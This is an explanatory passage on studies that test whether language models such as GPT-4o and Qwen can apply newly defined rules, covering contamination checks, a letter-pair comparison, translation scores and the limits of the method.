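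To check that the tasks were new, the researchers searched eight large training corpora for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. Only one phrase appeared. It occurred between one and four times in some of the corpora, in unrelated contexts. This makes direct recall very unlikely, but doesn't rule it out for models such as GPT-4o, whose training data are not public.

One comparison tested whether GPT-4o was following a rule or only repeating unusual text from its prompt. Two prompts contained the same list of rare letter pairs, but one asked for an ordinary English story and the other for a story in a language built from those pairs. The rare pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical English story and 57% of those in its typical story in the new language. If it had only been repeating the prompt, the two figures should have been similar.

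The hardest task was a translation into digits and punctuation marks, in which the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is an exact match with the answer key, Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen sometimes gave a perfect translation. The models did better on a similar task that used ordinary letters, so familiar symbols still seem to help when the task as a whole is new.

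These results show that some models can at least partly apply rules they have probably never seen before. They don't show that a model can work out a rule from examples, because the prompts stated the rules. Zimmerman and colleagues also left out counting, on the grounds that using a language doesn't require it. Their method could be adapted by defining new number words in the prompt and asking for counts in those words. The words wouldn't have appeared in the training text, but a model could still count in ordinary numbers and then translate, so it might still favour the new word for 30.

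Success on a new task is also easier to interpret than failure. A new task can rule out memorised answers as the reason for success, but a model may fail because the task is too long, the symbols are awkward or the instructions are hard to follow. Petty and colleagues tested models on random grammars they had not seen before, and the models still did better on small problems than on large ones.
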